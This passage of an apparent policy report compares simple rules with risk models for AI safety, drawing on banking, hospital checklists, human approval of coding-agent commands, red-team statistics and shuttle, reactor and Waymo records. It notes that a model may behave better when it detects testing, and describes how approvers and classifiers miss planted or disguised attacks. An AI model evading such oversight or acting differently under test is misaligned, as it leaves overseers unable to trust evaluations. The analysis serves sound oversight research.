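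The formula met its target when it had about 20 years of data. Adding a simple floor, which kept the estimated chance of default from falling below half its historical average, also helped. With the floor, losses exceeded capital only on the riskiest class of loans, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardised rule.

### Where complex models do better

The same studies also include cases where the formula did better than the simpler rules. Among the riskiest company loans, losses exceeded capital in 30% of years under Basel I, 19% under the standardised rule and 6% under the formula. Defaults on these loans were frequent, so even five years of data were informative. The formula also required two to three times as much capital.

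Haldane and Madouros found another reversal among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. They suggest that small banks may be easier to model, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning because American banks already had to meet a minimum. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on the Dog and the Frisbee*, found their case persuasive that simple rules predict crises better in most environments, but these American banks are an important exception.

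Haldane and Madouros tested how much the amount of data matters by drawing random samples of these American banks and using them to predict failures among the rest. With a sample of 100, a model with five indicators did worse than any one of those indicators alone, and even worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With 1,000, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and easily sold assets a bank held.

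A simple rule and a fully fitted model are also not the only choices. Regularisation is a family of techniques that let a model learn from data but pull its estimates towards something simple. In the example of the firm predicting incident costs, an analyst could take a weighted average of the rule's answer and the model's. If the model gets weight *w*, the squared error is

*w*² × 10/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × 0.04.

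| Past cases | Rule alone | Model alone | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 250 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The best weighted average of the rule's and the model's predictions always has a smaller error than either alone. At 250 cases, where the rule and the model are equally accurate, it halves the error. But the analyst has to choose the weights without knowing the rule's bias. With 50 cases and equal weights, the average has an error of 0.06, which is larger than the rule's.

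The psychologists Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) proved that tallying and take-the-best are each equivalent to a statistical model with an infinitely strong prior assumption about the weights. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no such assumption. In all their simulations, a model in between predicted best. On this account, heuristics beat regression because regression fits small samples too closely, and an analyst who gives less weight to the information that heuristics ignore will do better than one who discards it.

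*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, PNAS, 2025) describes a finding called double descent. When fitted to noisy points from a cubic curve, a polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, as the London example would suggest, but one of degree 1,000 predicts well again. With so many terms, countless curves fit the data, and the usual fitting methods tend to produce a smooth one. Very large models have also successfully predicted the shapes of proteins and improved climate forecasts. A large number of parameters is therefore no longer a good reason to expect poor predictions.

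Dubova and colleagues see a place for simple models. They find little evidence that complex ones are better at predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes or how children in fragile families will fare. They think a simplification helps if it rests on a reliable assumption and hurts if it doesn't. For example, it is usually right to assume that a new, untested drug has no effect, but wrong to assume that aspirin has no side effects. They also say it remains unclear how well huge models perform in entirely new settings. A new AI system with new capabilities often presents such a setting.

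### Formulas, experts and risk matrices

The alternative to both rules and models is often an expert who judges each case. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well. A review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in only a few. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that the weights in a formula hardly matter. Formulas with equal weights still beat the experts, as long as someone had picked the right facts and knew whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome.

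Supporters of either simple rules or risk models can cite these results, since Dawes's equal-weight formula is a tally and Meehl's formulas were statistical models. The results are evidence against unaided judgement, such as a committee's view that a developer has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. They don't settle the debate for AI, because the researchers had many past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters to show which facts matter. Meehl also thought an expert should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg.

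A risk matrix is a common compromise between a rule and a calculation, and the EU's code of practice accepts it. The matrix is a grid of likelihood against impact, and the cell where a hazard's two grades meet gives its overall rating. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a matrix can rank hazards worse than a coin toss. For example, a matrix might call likelihoods and impacts below 0.5 "low" and those above it "high", with impact measured in millions of dollars. It would rate a hazard with two lows as low, and a hazard with one high and one low as medium.

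| Hazard (invented) | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | $65,000 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | $140,000 |
| Rare and serious | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | $65,000 |

The hazard with the lowest rating has more than twice the expected loss of the others. The ranking is also reversed for any hazards whose likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, because every "low" one has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one. A coin toss would rank half of those pairs correctly. Cox found the problem to be worst when likelihood falls as impact rises. That pattern is plausible for AI systems, which make small mistakes every day and might cause a catastrophe once. A developer who has numbers for likelihood and impact would do better to multiply them than to convert them into grades.

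### Which conditions hold for AI deployment

*The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) traces the idea of ecological rationality to Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. On this view, people should judge a decision strategy by how well it works in its environment, not by whether it obeys the axioms of logic. No heuristic is therefore good everywhere, and *Fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, 2025) sets out conditions under which heuristics perform well or badly. Simple rules do better in the tests when data are few, when the environment is unstable, and when one cue dominates or many cues repeat the same information.

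How much data a developer has depends on the question. The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported produced plenty of data for estimating how often those attacks worked on each of the 13 models. But someone who wants to predict how well the next model will resist, based on its size, training and other features, has only 13 cases. A regression with six cues would have to estimate seven numbers from them. For disasters there are no cases, so a developer can neither fit a complex model nor test a simple rule.

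The environment is unstable because developers replace their models within months and attackers change their methods. A firm that gives an agent more freedom after a year without incidents is repeating the mistake banks made with their five-year estimates. The equivalent of the capital floor would be a minimum set of restrictions that stay in place however clean the agent's record is. But a fixed rule can also go out of date if the one fact it relies on stops mattering. For example, a compute threshold becomes less meaningful as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computation.

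A cue dominates when its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the less important cues. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so take-the-best makes the same choices as the full weighted sum. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in four of the 20 prediction problems. Data theft through planted instructions comes close to it, because an agent that has no way to send anything out cannot leak data, however likely it is to follow those instructions. No one has identified a comparable factor for biological weapons or loss of control. The danger in those cases depends on the model's abilities, its safeguards and the number of people who would misuse it, and one of these can offset another.

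Simple rules are safe when cues are redundant, because a user who checks one cue learns most of what the others would show. If AI models that do well on one test of dangerous skills do well on all of them, a threshold on a single test loses little. The experts in SaferAI's workshop disagreed about whether this is still true of newer models. If the cues carry separate information, the choice of heuristic matters. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that take-the-best usually beats tallying when there are few cues relative to the number of objects. Tallying improves with more cues, but a rule with only three conditions can't benefit much from this.

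People also need feedback to find out which strategy fits. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked volunteers to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Once the volunteers heard the correct answers, they used take-the-best more and more in an environment that suited it, and less in one that suited weighing all the cues. Developers quickly find out about everyday errors, but they rarely learn whether a model they held back would have been harmless.

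These conditions favour simple rules for rare and serious harms, where data are scarcest, and fitted or regularised models for frequent ones. The argument applies most directly to rules that make predictions, such as a capability threshold, which uses a test score as a sign of later harm. It applies less to Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which mostly works by removing the means to do damage, whether or not anyone predicted the attack.

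In most of the tests, also, nobody was trying to defeat the rule. Cities don't adopt rent control to mislead forecasters, and patients can't change their electrocardiogram results. Banks are a partial exception because they could adjust their estimates to lower their capital requirements, but Aikman and colleagues left that possibility out of their simulation. An attacker can study a published rule and choose a method it doesn't cover, so the rule may become less accurate than it was on past cases.

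## What medical checklists show about whether rules get followed

An accurate rule does no good if people don't follow it. Hospitals have tested this on a large scale by introducing short checklists and then counting infections, complications and deaths. A checklist mostly names steps that staff already agree they should take, unlike the heart-attack tree, which doctors use to make a decision. The studies therefore show whether a checklist gets staff to take those steps, and whether patients do better when they do.

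### Michigan, eight hospitals and Norway

Many intensive-care patients have a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) attributes up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units to the resulting infections. The researchers tested a programme built around five steps: wash hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter at the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer need.

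The programme ran in 103 units, nearly all in Michigan. Within three months the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero, so at least half of the units had no infections in that quarter. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% reduction. Almost half of the units supplied no figures from before the programme, but the results were similar in those that did. Nobody recorded how often staff followed the five steps.

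The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for example, who the patient is and that no sponge is missing. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied eight hospitals from Seattle to rural Tanzania, following 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

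With the checklist, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to only 57%. Deaths nearly halved even though more than two patients in five still missed at least one measure. The checklist may also have helped in ways that the six measures don't capture, such as getting the team to talk to one another, or something else may have improved at the same time. The fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the four hospitals in poorer countries.

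Both studies compared patients before and after a change, so their estimates of the checklist's effect include the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that infections fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 in wards that adopt a checklist, and from 10 to 7 in wards that don't. The checklist then accounts for one of the four infections avoided, but someone who looked only at the wards that adopted it would credit it with all four. Staff may also work more carefully because they know researchers are watching, which is called the Hawthorne effect. A randomised trial addresses the first problem by assigning the checklist at random, so that both groups go through the same general changes. It addresses the second only if the researchers watch both groups equally.

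Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran such a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, three to four weeks apart, and those that had not yet adopted it served as the comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

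Teams completed the whole list in 73% of the operations after its introduction, and the complication rate in those operations was 11.5%. The figures imply a rate of about 15% where teams used part of the list or none of it, which is also well below the 19.9% before teams had the list. Partial use may have helped, or teams may have skipped the list in simpler operations. The trial randomised only five departments, so it is less conclusive than its 5,295 operations suggest. It is still better evidence than the study in eight hospitals, which also found fewer complications after the hospitals introduced a checklist.

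*Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study by Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues of an English copy of the programme, reviews later research that checked the Michigan results against comparison groups. Deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. *Explaining Matching Michigan* concludes that the Michigan effect was probably real. The English copy, in more than 200 units, may have done no better than a trend already under way.

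### Ontario and Uttar Pradesh

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

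This is also a before-and-after study, so it can't prove that the checklist did nothing. Its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the small fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives saved in three months. But the result rules out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues found. Surgical results also tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look better than it was.

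Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Urbach and colleagues doubt that this figure means much and suggest that poor adherence may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Patients there had lower odds of dying only if the team had completed the list. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a team has less time to complete the list when a patient is bleeding to death.

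Poor adherence doesn't explain the disappointing result in India as easily. The BetterBirth trial tested a WHO childbirth checklist in 60 pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, with one facility in each pair randomly chosen to receive it. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) reports results for 157,145 mothers and their babies. The facilities with the checklist also got eight months of coaching, with an average of 42 day-long visits each.

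*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* reports that coaching changed what birth attendants did, but gives no sign that it made births safer. Observers tracked 18 essential practices, such as washing hands and taking the mother's blood pressure. After two months, attendants carried out 73% of them in facilities with the programme and 42% in the others. The mother or baby died, or the mother had a severe complication, in 15.1% of births with the programme and 15.3% without it. The margin of error runs from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase in this rate, so a modest benefit is possible.

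The improvement in practice also faded. Four months after the coaches left, attendants carried out 62% of the practices. They gave mothers oxytocin, a drug that prevents heavy bleeding, soon after 54% of births, down from 80%. Checklist use on admission fell from 57% of births to 17%.

A newer analysis, *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), pools BetterBirth with two smaller randomised trials, in Indonesia and Pakistan. The researchers, some of whom worked on the original trials, again found better practice and no overall difference in deaths across 169,511 births. But in months when observers were present, facilities with the checklist had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births than those without it.

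Kaplan and colleagues take this to mean that the checklist can save lives where conditions lead staff to use it. The finding fits that explanation, but it comes from only part of the data, and the margin of error runs from about 1 to more than 18 fewer stillbirths. The reduction is also surprisingly large, given that the facilities started with about 16 stillbirths per 1,000 births. The pooled result is not much of an independent check on BetterBirth, which supplied more than nine-tenths of the births.

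### What Michigan had besides a list

In 2011, Dixon-Woods and colleagues re-examined the Michigan programme to explain why it had worked. According to *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*, they argued that the programme was a complex social intervention, and that early reports had helped spread a myth that a "simple checklist" was responsible for its success.

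Part of the programme was to make supplies easier to find, since a doctor who has to search for the right disinfectant is more likely to do without. Before the programme, only 19% of the hospitals put chlorhexidine in the catheter kits for their intensive care units. The researchers wrote to every hospital's chief executive asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 64% had it on the carts that held all the supplies for inserting a catheter.

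Michigan's staff also had the authority to halt a procedure if a clinician skipped a step, and were instructed to do so unless the case was an emergency. A checklist is of little use if a junior member of staff knows that a surgeon has not washed but could damage their career by objecting.

Each team also received its unit's infection count every month and its infection rate every quarter. Infection-control specialists from outside the unit collected the figures. These reports made it hard for a unit to believe it was doing well just because its forms were complete. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each team included a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse, and teams from across the state met twice a year. Dixon-Woods and colleagues thought peer pressure in this network was one reason units kept to the programme.

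Ontario had much less of this. Most hospitals ran some kind of training when they introduced the checklist, but the province did not require team training. It required hospitals to publish the percentage of operations with a completed checklist, which could reach 100% without any change in the operating room.

The result in India is harder to explain this way, because BetterBirth had coaches, local champions and rapid feedback. But it provided no training in clinical skills and no supplies except paper copies of the checklist. An attendant who finds that a newborn isn't breathing has to know what to do, and may need a hospital to send the baby to. Following a rule helps only as far as its steps address the cause of the harm.

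These explanations all came after the results. Pronovost and colleagues could not separate the effects of each part of their programme, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the carts, the feedback or the checklist.

### Do people read what they approve?

Meta's Agents Rule of Two relies on human approval when an agent needs all three risky properties, so it depends on the person paying attention. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely at what they are approving.

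According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything automatically, though a user may reject a plan simply because they wanted the program built differently.

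Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The AI classifier that replaces the user in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%.

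Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default, which is a reason for some caution. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer looking after a company's live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and the planted commands were not disguised.

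Figures from real use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that the company's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

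Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some time turned off Claude Code's permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A company that requires human approval may find, like Ontario's health ministry, that people mostly don't follow the requirement.

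### Human approval as a safeguard

The invented email agent example assumed that the approver, an employee paid $20,000 a year, would catch nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. The table changes only that share, to show how much depends on the approver.

| Share caught | Origin of the figure | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus loss and wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Invented for the example | $5,000 | $55,000 |
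| 40% | Same result as no supervision | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | $41,500 | $18,500 |
| 13.6% | Testers on average | $43,200 | $16,800 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more requests | $47,500 | $12,500 |

If its approver were as inattentive as the average tester, the firm would satisfy Meta's rule but be $13,200 a year worse off than if it had ignored the rule. Approving emails is different from approving commands, so the catch rate could be much higher or lower. A firm that relies on approval should measure its own catch rate.

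It could do so as the experiment did, by planting harmless fake attacks among the real requests and counting how many its staff refuse. The approvers could then see the results every month, as Michigan's units saw their infection figures. A log showing that an employee approved every message is no better evidence that a rule was followed than Ontario's completed checklists were. It is unknown whether such feedback would make approvers more attentive, or for how long.

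The number of requests probably matters too. A surgical team stops for the checklist three times in an operation, while Anthropic says that a developer answering permission requests may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Meta suggests reducing the requests from an email agent by letting it write freely to trusted recipients and requiring approval only for other messages. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user has to approve actions again only after the classifier has blocked three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes more sense if they have not already had to approve many trivial requests.

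Michigan's experience with authority and supplies suggests two further changes. A developer who approves their own agent's actions also wants the job finished, so a firm might give the decision to a colleague who loses nothing by refusing. A firm can also give its developers a ready-made sandbox to make it easy to run agents safely, just as the cart put the disinfectant within reach.

Approving an AI agent's commands differs from following a medical checklist in several ways. People using a checklist do the same familiar thing for every patient, whereas an approver has to recognise a rare danger in a command they may never have seen before. Almost every request is safe, so approvers learn from experience that saying yes has no consequences. Hospitals also find out about most infections, because patients fall ill, but a firm may never discover that an agent sent its mail to a stranger. And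 hospital staff have to wash their own hands, while a software company can replace its approver with a classifier.

Above all, infections do not adapt to the checklist. Chlorhexidine stays just as effective after a thousand patients and after the five steps are published. But an attacker who knows that a person approves each action can make a harmful request look routine, or hold it back until late in a long session. The testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands, and there is no reason to expect them to do better with disguised ones.

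Automated checks have the same problem. Claude Code's classifier missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to find weaknesses in it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had missed before. It also let through about 2% of the attacks it had previously stopped.

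## Whether the probability of a rare disaster can be estimated before release

Anthropic can measure how often Claude Code's classifier misses an attack because the misses are frequent enough to count. A developer worried about a disaster that happens once in a million uses will probably see no failures before release, and has to decide how much that should reassure them.

### What a clean test proves

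Suppose a model does harm in a share *p* of its uses, and a developer runs *n* independent trials. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a clean result would take a lot of luck, so the developer can reject any *p* that makes a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest *p* that remains is the solution of

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

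If a system completes 520 trials without causing harm, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 1 in 174. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials, and a single failure among them would raise it by more than half. Even at a harm rate of one in a million, a service with 100 million uses a day would cause harm about 100 times a day.

The bound doesn't tell anyone whether to release the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change a decision-maker's mind. The calculation compares a dangerous model, with harm rate *p*, and an acceptable one with half that rate. A clean result is less likely from the dangerous model, by a factor of

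[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 520 trials and a *p* of 1 in 100, the factor is 0.07. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable should now put the odds at about 14 to 1 that it is acceptable. With a *p* of 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77 and the odds are only about 1.3 to 1.

How far the odds need to move depends on how bad each error would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, release is worthwhile only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the model is acceptable. The last column of the table shows how many clean trials it takes to reach that threshold, starting from even odds.

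| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean trials for a 95% bound at that rate | Clean trials to justify release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The eight public test sets Kaur examined have 250 to 2,100 items, so even the largest is big enough only for the first row. If a developer can run 100,000 trials and the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result cuts the odds of danger by less than half. Kaur advises developers in that position to look for other kinds of evidence instead of a bigger test.

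The last column depends on the starting odds, which are also an estimate. In the first row, someone who thought beforehand that the model had only a 10% chance of being dangerous would need about 480 clean trials instead of 915.

Requiring a result with no failures would also reject almost every acceptable model. In the second row, an acceptable model does harm once in 2,000 uses, so it would fail four or five times on average in 9,204 trials and have only a 1% chance of no failures. A fairer test would count the failures and compare them with the nine or so expected from a dangerous model. But on the same assumptions, an acceptable model would then typically need about 30,000 trials to provide equally strong evidence.

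Kaur finds that a developer gains more from making a test better at separating dangerous models from acceptable ones than from making it larger. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would get a dangerous model to do harm in 90% of its campaigns, and an acceptable model in 10%. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward the model being acceptable by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Three failed campaigns shift the odds by a factor of 729, which is more than the hundredfold shift needed. But if the attackers would also succeed against an acceptable model in 85% of campaigns, five failures shift the odds by less than a single failure did in the first case.

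Those percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real values. To measure the first, it needs a model it knows is dangerous. The second is harder to measure because somebody must first establish that a model is acceptable. If an attacker adjusts each prompt based on the last answer, the whole campaign is only one trial, and a developer who counted every prompt separately would greatly overstate the evidence.

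All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. With 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a developer needs 3.4 times as many prompts, or about ten million trials instead of three million. Kaur also compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This mismatch matters less for a test of deliberate attacks, which may not look like ordinary use either. If a model detects that it is being tested, all such evidence is weaker, because the model may behave better in the test than after release.

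### Shuttle and reactor estimates against the record

When trials can't establish the probability of a disaster, engineers estimate it from what they know of the parts. Few such estimates have ever been checked against a long enough record. The Space Shuttle is one of the clearest cases, because estimates of the risk within NASA differed by a factor of a thousand.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster, asked how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, and managers 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

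The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of two or more losses was about one in a million under the managers' risk estimate and 39% under the engineers' estimate.

Feynman collected these estimates after Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, which may have influenced the engineers. The 110 later flights are a fairer test, and one of them ended in a loss. The engineers' figure implied a 67% chance of at least one loss in those flights and the managers' figure implied 0.1%, so the managers were still badly wrong.

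The record doesn't show that the engineers were right, though. Two losses in 135 flights are consistent with a constant risk per flight of anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, and the risk was not constant. At the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated that it had been roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last.

Feynman also objected to managers treating earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before Challenger, but managers considered the damage acceptable because those shuttles returned safely. An analyst would have counted those flights as near misses and raised the estimated probability of a disaster.

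Reactors have a longer record, but it is harder to interpret. The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Large accidents destroyed or melted five reactor cores in that time, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, not counting several smaller meltdowns in early reactors. WASH-1400 had estimated one per 20,000. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists regulators' core-damage targets as one in 10,000 reactor-years for the United States and Japan, and one in 100,000 for France, Russia, Canada and Finland.

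Defenders of these estimates reply that the comparison is unfair. WASH-1400 examined two American plants, and nobody meant its figure to apply to a Soviet reactor of a quite different design or a Japanese plant behind a low sea wall. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. If the true rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record is only weak evidence against the estimate. The three Fukushima reactors failed because of a single tsunami. If their meltdowns count as one accident, the world has had three accidents where WASH-1400's rate predicts one, and three or more would happen by chance 8% of the time. Operators have also fixed many of the weaknesses that risk assessments and accidents revealed, so the old record may overstate the present risk.

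The record can't refute the estimate, as the reply says, but the reply is less reassuring about Fukushima, where one wave disabled the backup power of several reactors at once. Critics of WASH-1400 had warned about this kind of shared cause. An analyst who leaves out floods estimates only the chance of a meltdown without a flood, while a regulator deciding whether to license a plant needs the chance of a meltdown from any cause. After half a century of operation, the most anyone can say is that the early figure was between about right and several times too low. AI developers replace their models within months, so no single model will build up a record that long.

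### Waymo's miles and a freeway ban

Self-driving cars are an example of risk estimation with plentiful data. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published an analysis in September 2026 that covers 271 million miles without a human driver. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If those 841 crashes are an 82% reduction, Waymo had about 185 such crashes, and people driving the same distance would have had about 1,026.

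With 185 crashes, chance would move Waymo's rate by only about 15% either way. The comparison with human drivers is less certain because it depends on how the company estimated what those drivers would have done. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but advises readers to consider the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

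This is much better evidence than anyone has about AI and biological weapons, but it is still too little to estimate the rates of rarer events well. If some kind of accident had never happened in 271 million miles, its rate by the 3/*n* rule would be below about one in 90 million miles. The death rate on American roads is about one per 80 million miles, so 271 million miles without a death would barely be enough to show that the cars were no deadlier than the average driver.

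In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes two incidents. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents at the closure involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

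The regulator and the company could both be right. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't appear in a count of injuries, just as damaged seals did not appear in a count of lost shuttles. The average also describes the cars' driving so far, and a serious hazard that arises mainly in freeway work zones might not change it much. The three cars at the closure were hardly independent trials, because cars with the same software may all make the same mistake in the same place. A fault that has caused no injuries yet could therefore cause several in one night.

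California didn't need to estimate the probability of a disaster before barring Waymo's cars from freeways. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones there despite earlier corrections. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban stays in place until Waymo corrects the problem. The ban is a fixed rule that addresses a known gap in the data, and the crash statistics can still be used to support driving elsewhere. But the ban could also cause injuries, since some passengers will now travel the same freeways with human drivers, who crash more often according to Waymo's figures. Estimating whether it prevents more injuries than it causes would require a risk model.

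### How inputs age

Waymo can keep updating its estimate as its cars drive more miles. Estimates of what criminals could do with an AI model usually rest on a study of an earlier model, and that study can be out of date by the time anyone uses it.

The best direct evidence on whether language models help novices with biology comes from a trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Neither group received instructions for the laboratory work.

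Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that this comparison alone cannot rule out that AI cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

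This result is useful for a risk model because it replaces a guess about one factor with a measurement and a plausible upper limit. It also corrects the impression given by biology benchmarks, because models that outscored experts on written questions did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. But the limit applies only to the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, when those models were already being replaced, and by September Anthropic was treating its newest model as able to help with existing kinds of biological weapon. An analyst who still used 1.4 in December 2026 would be assuming that more than a year of progress had made no difference, but any larger number would again be a guess.

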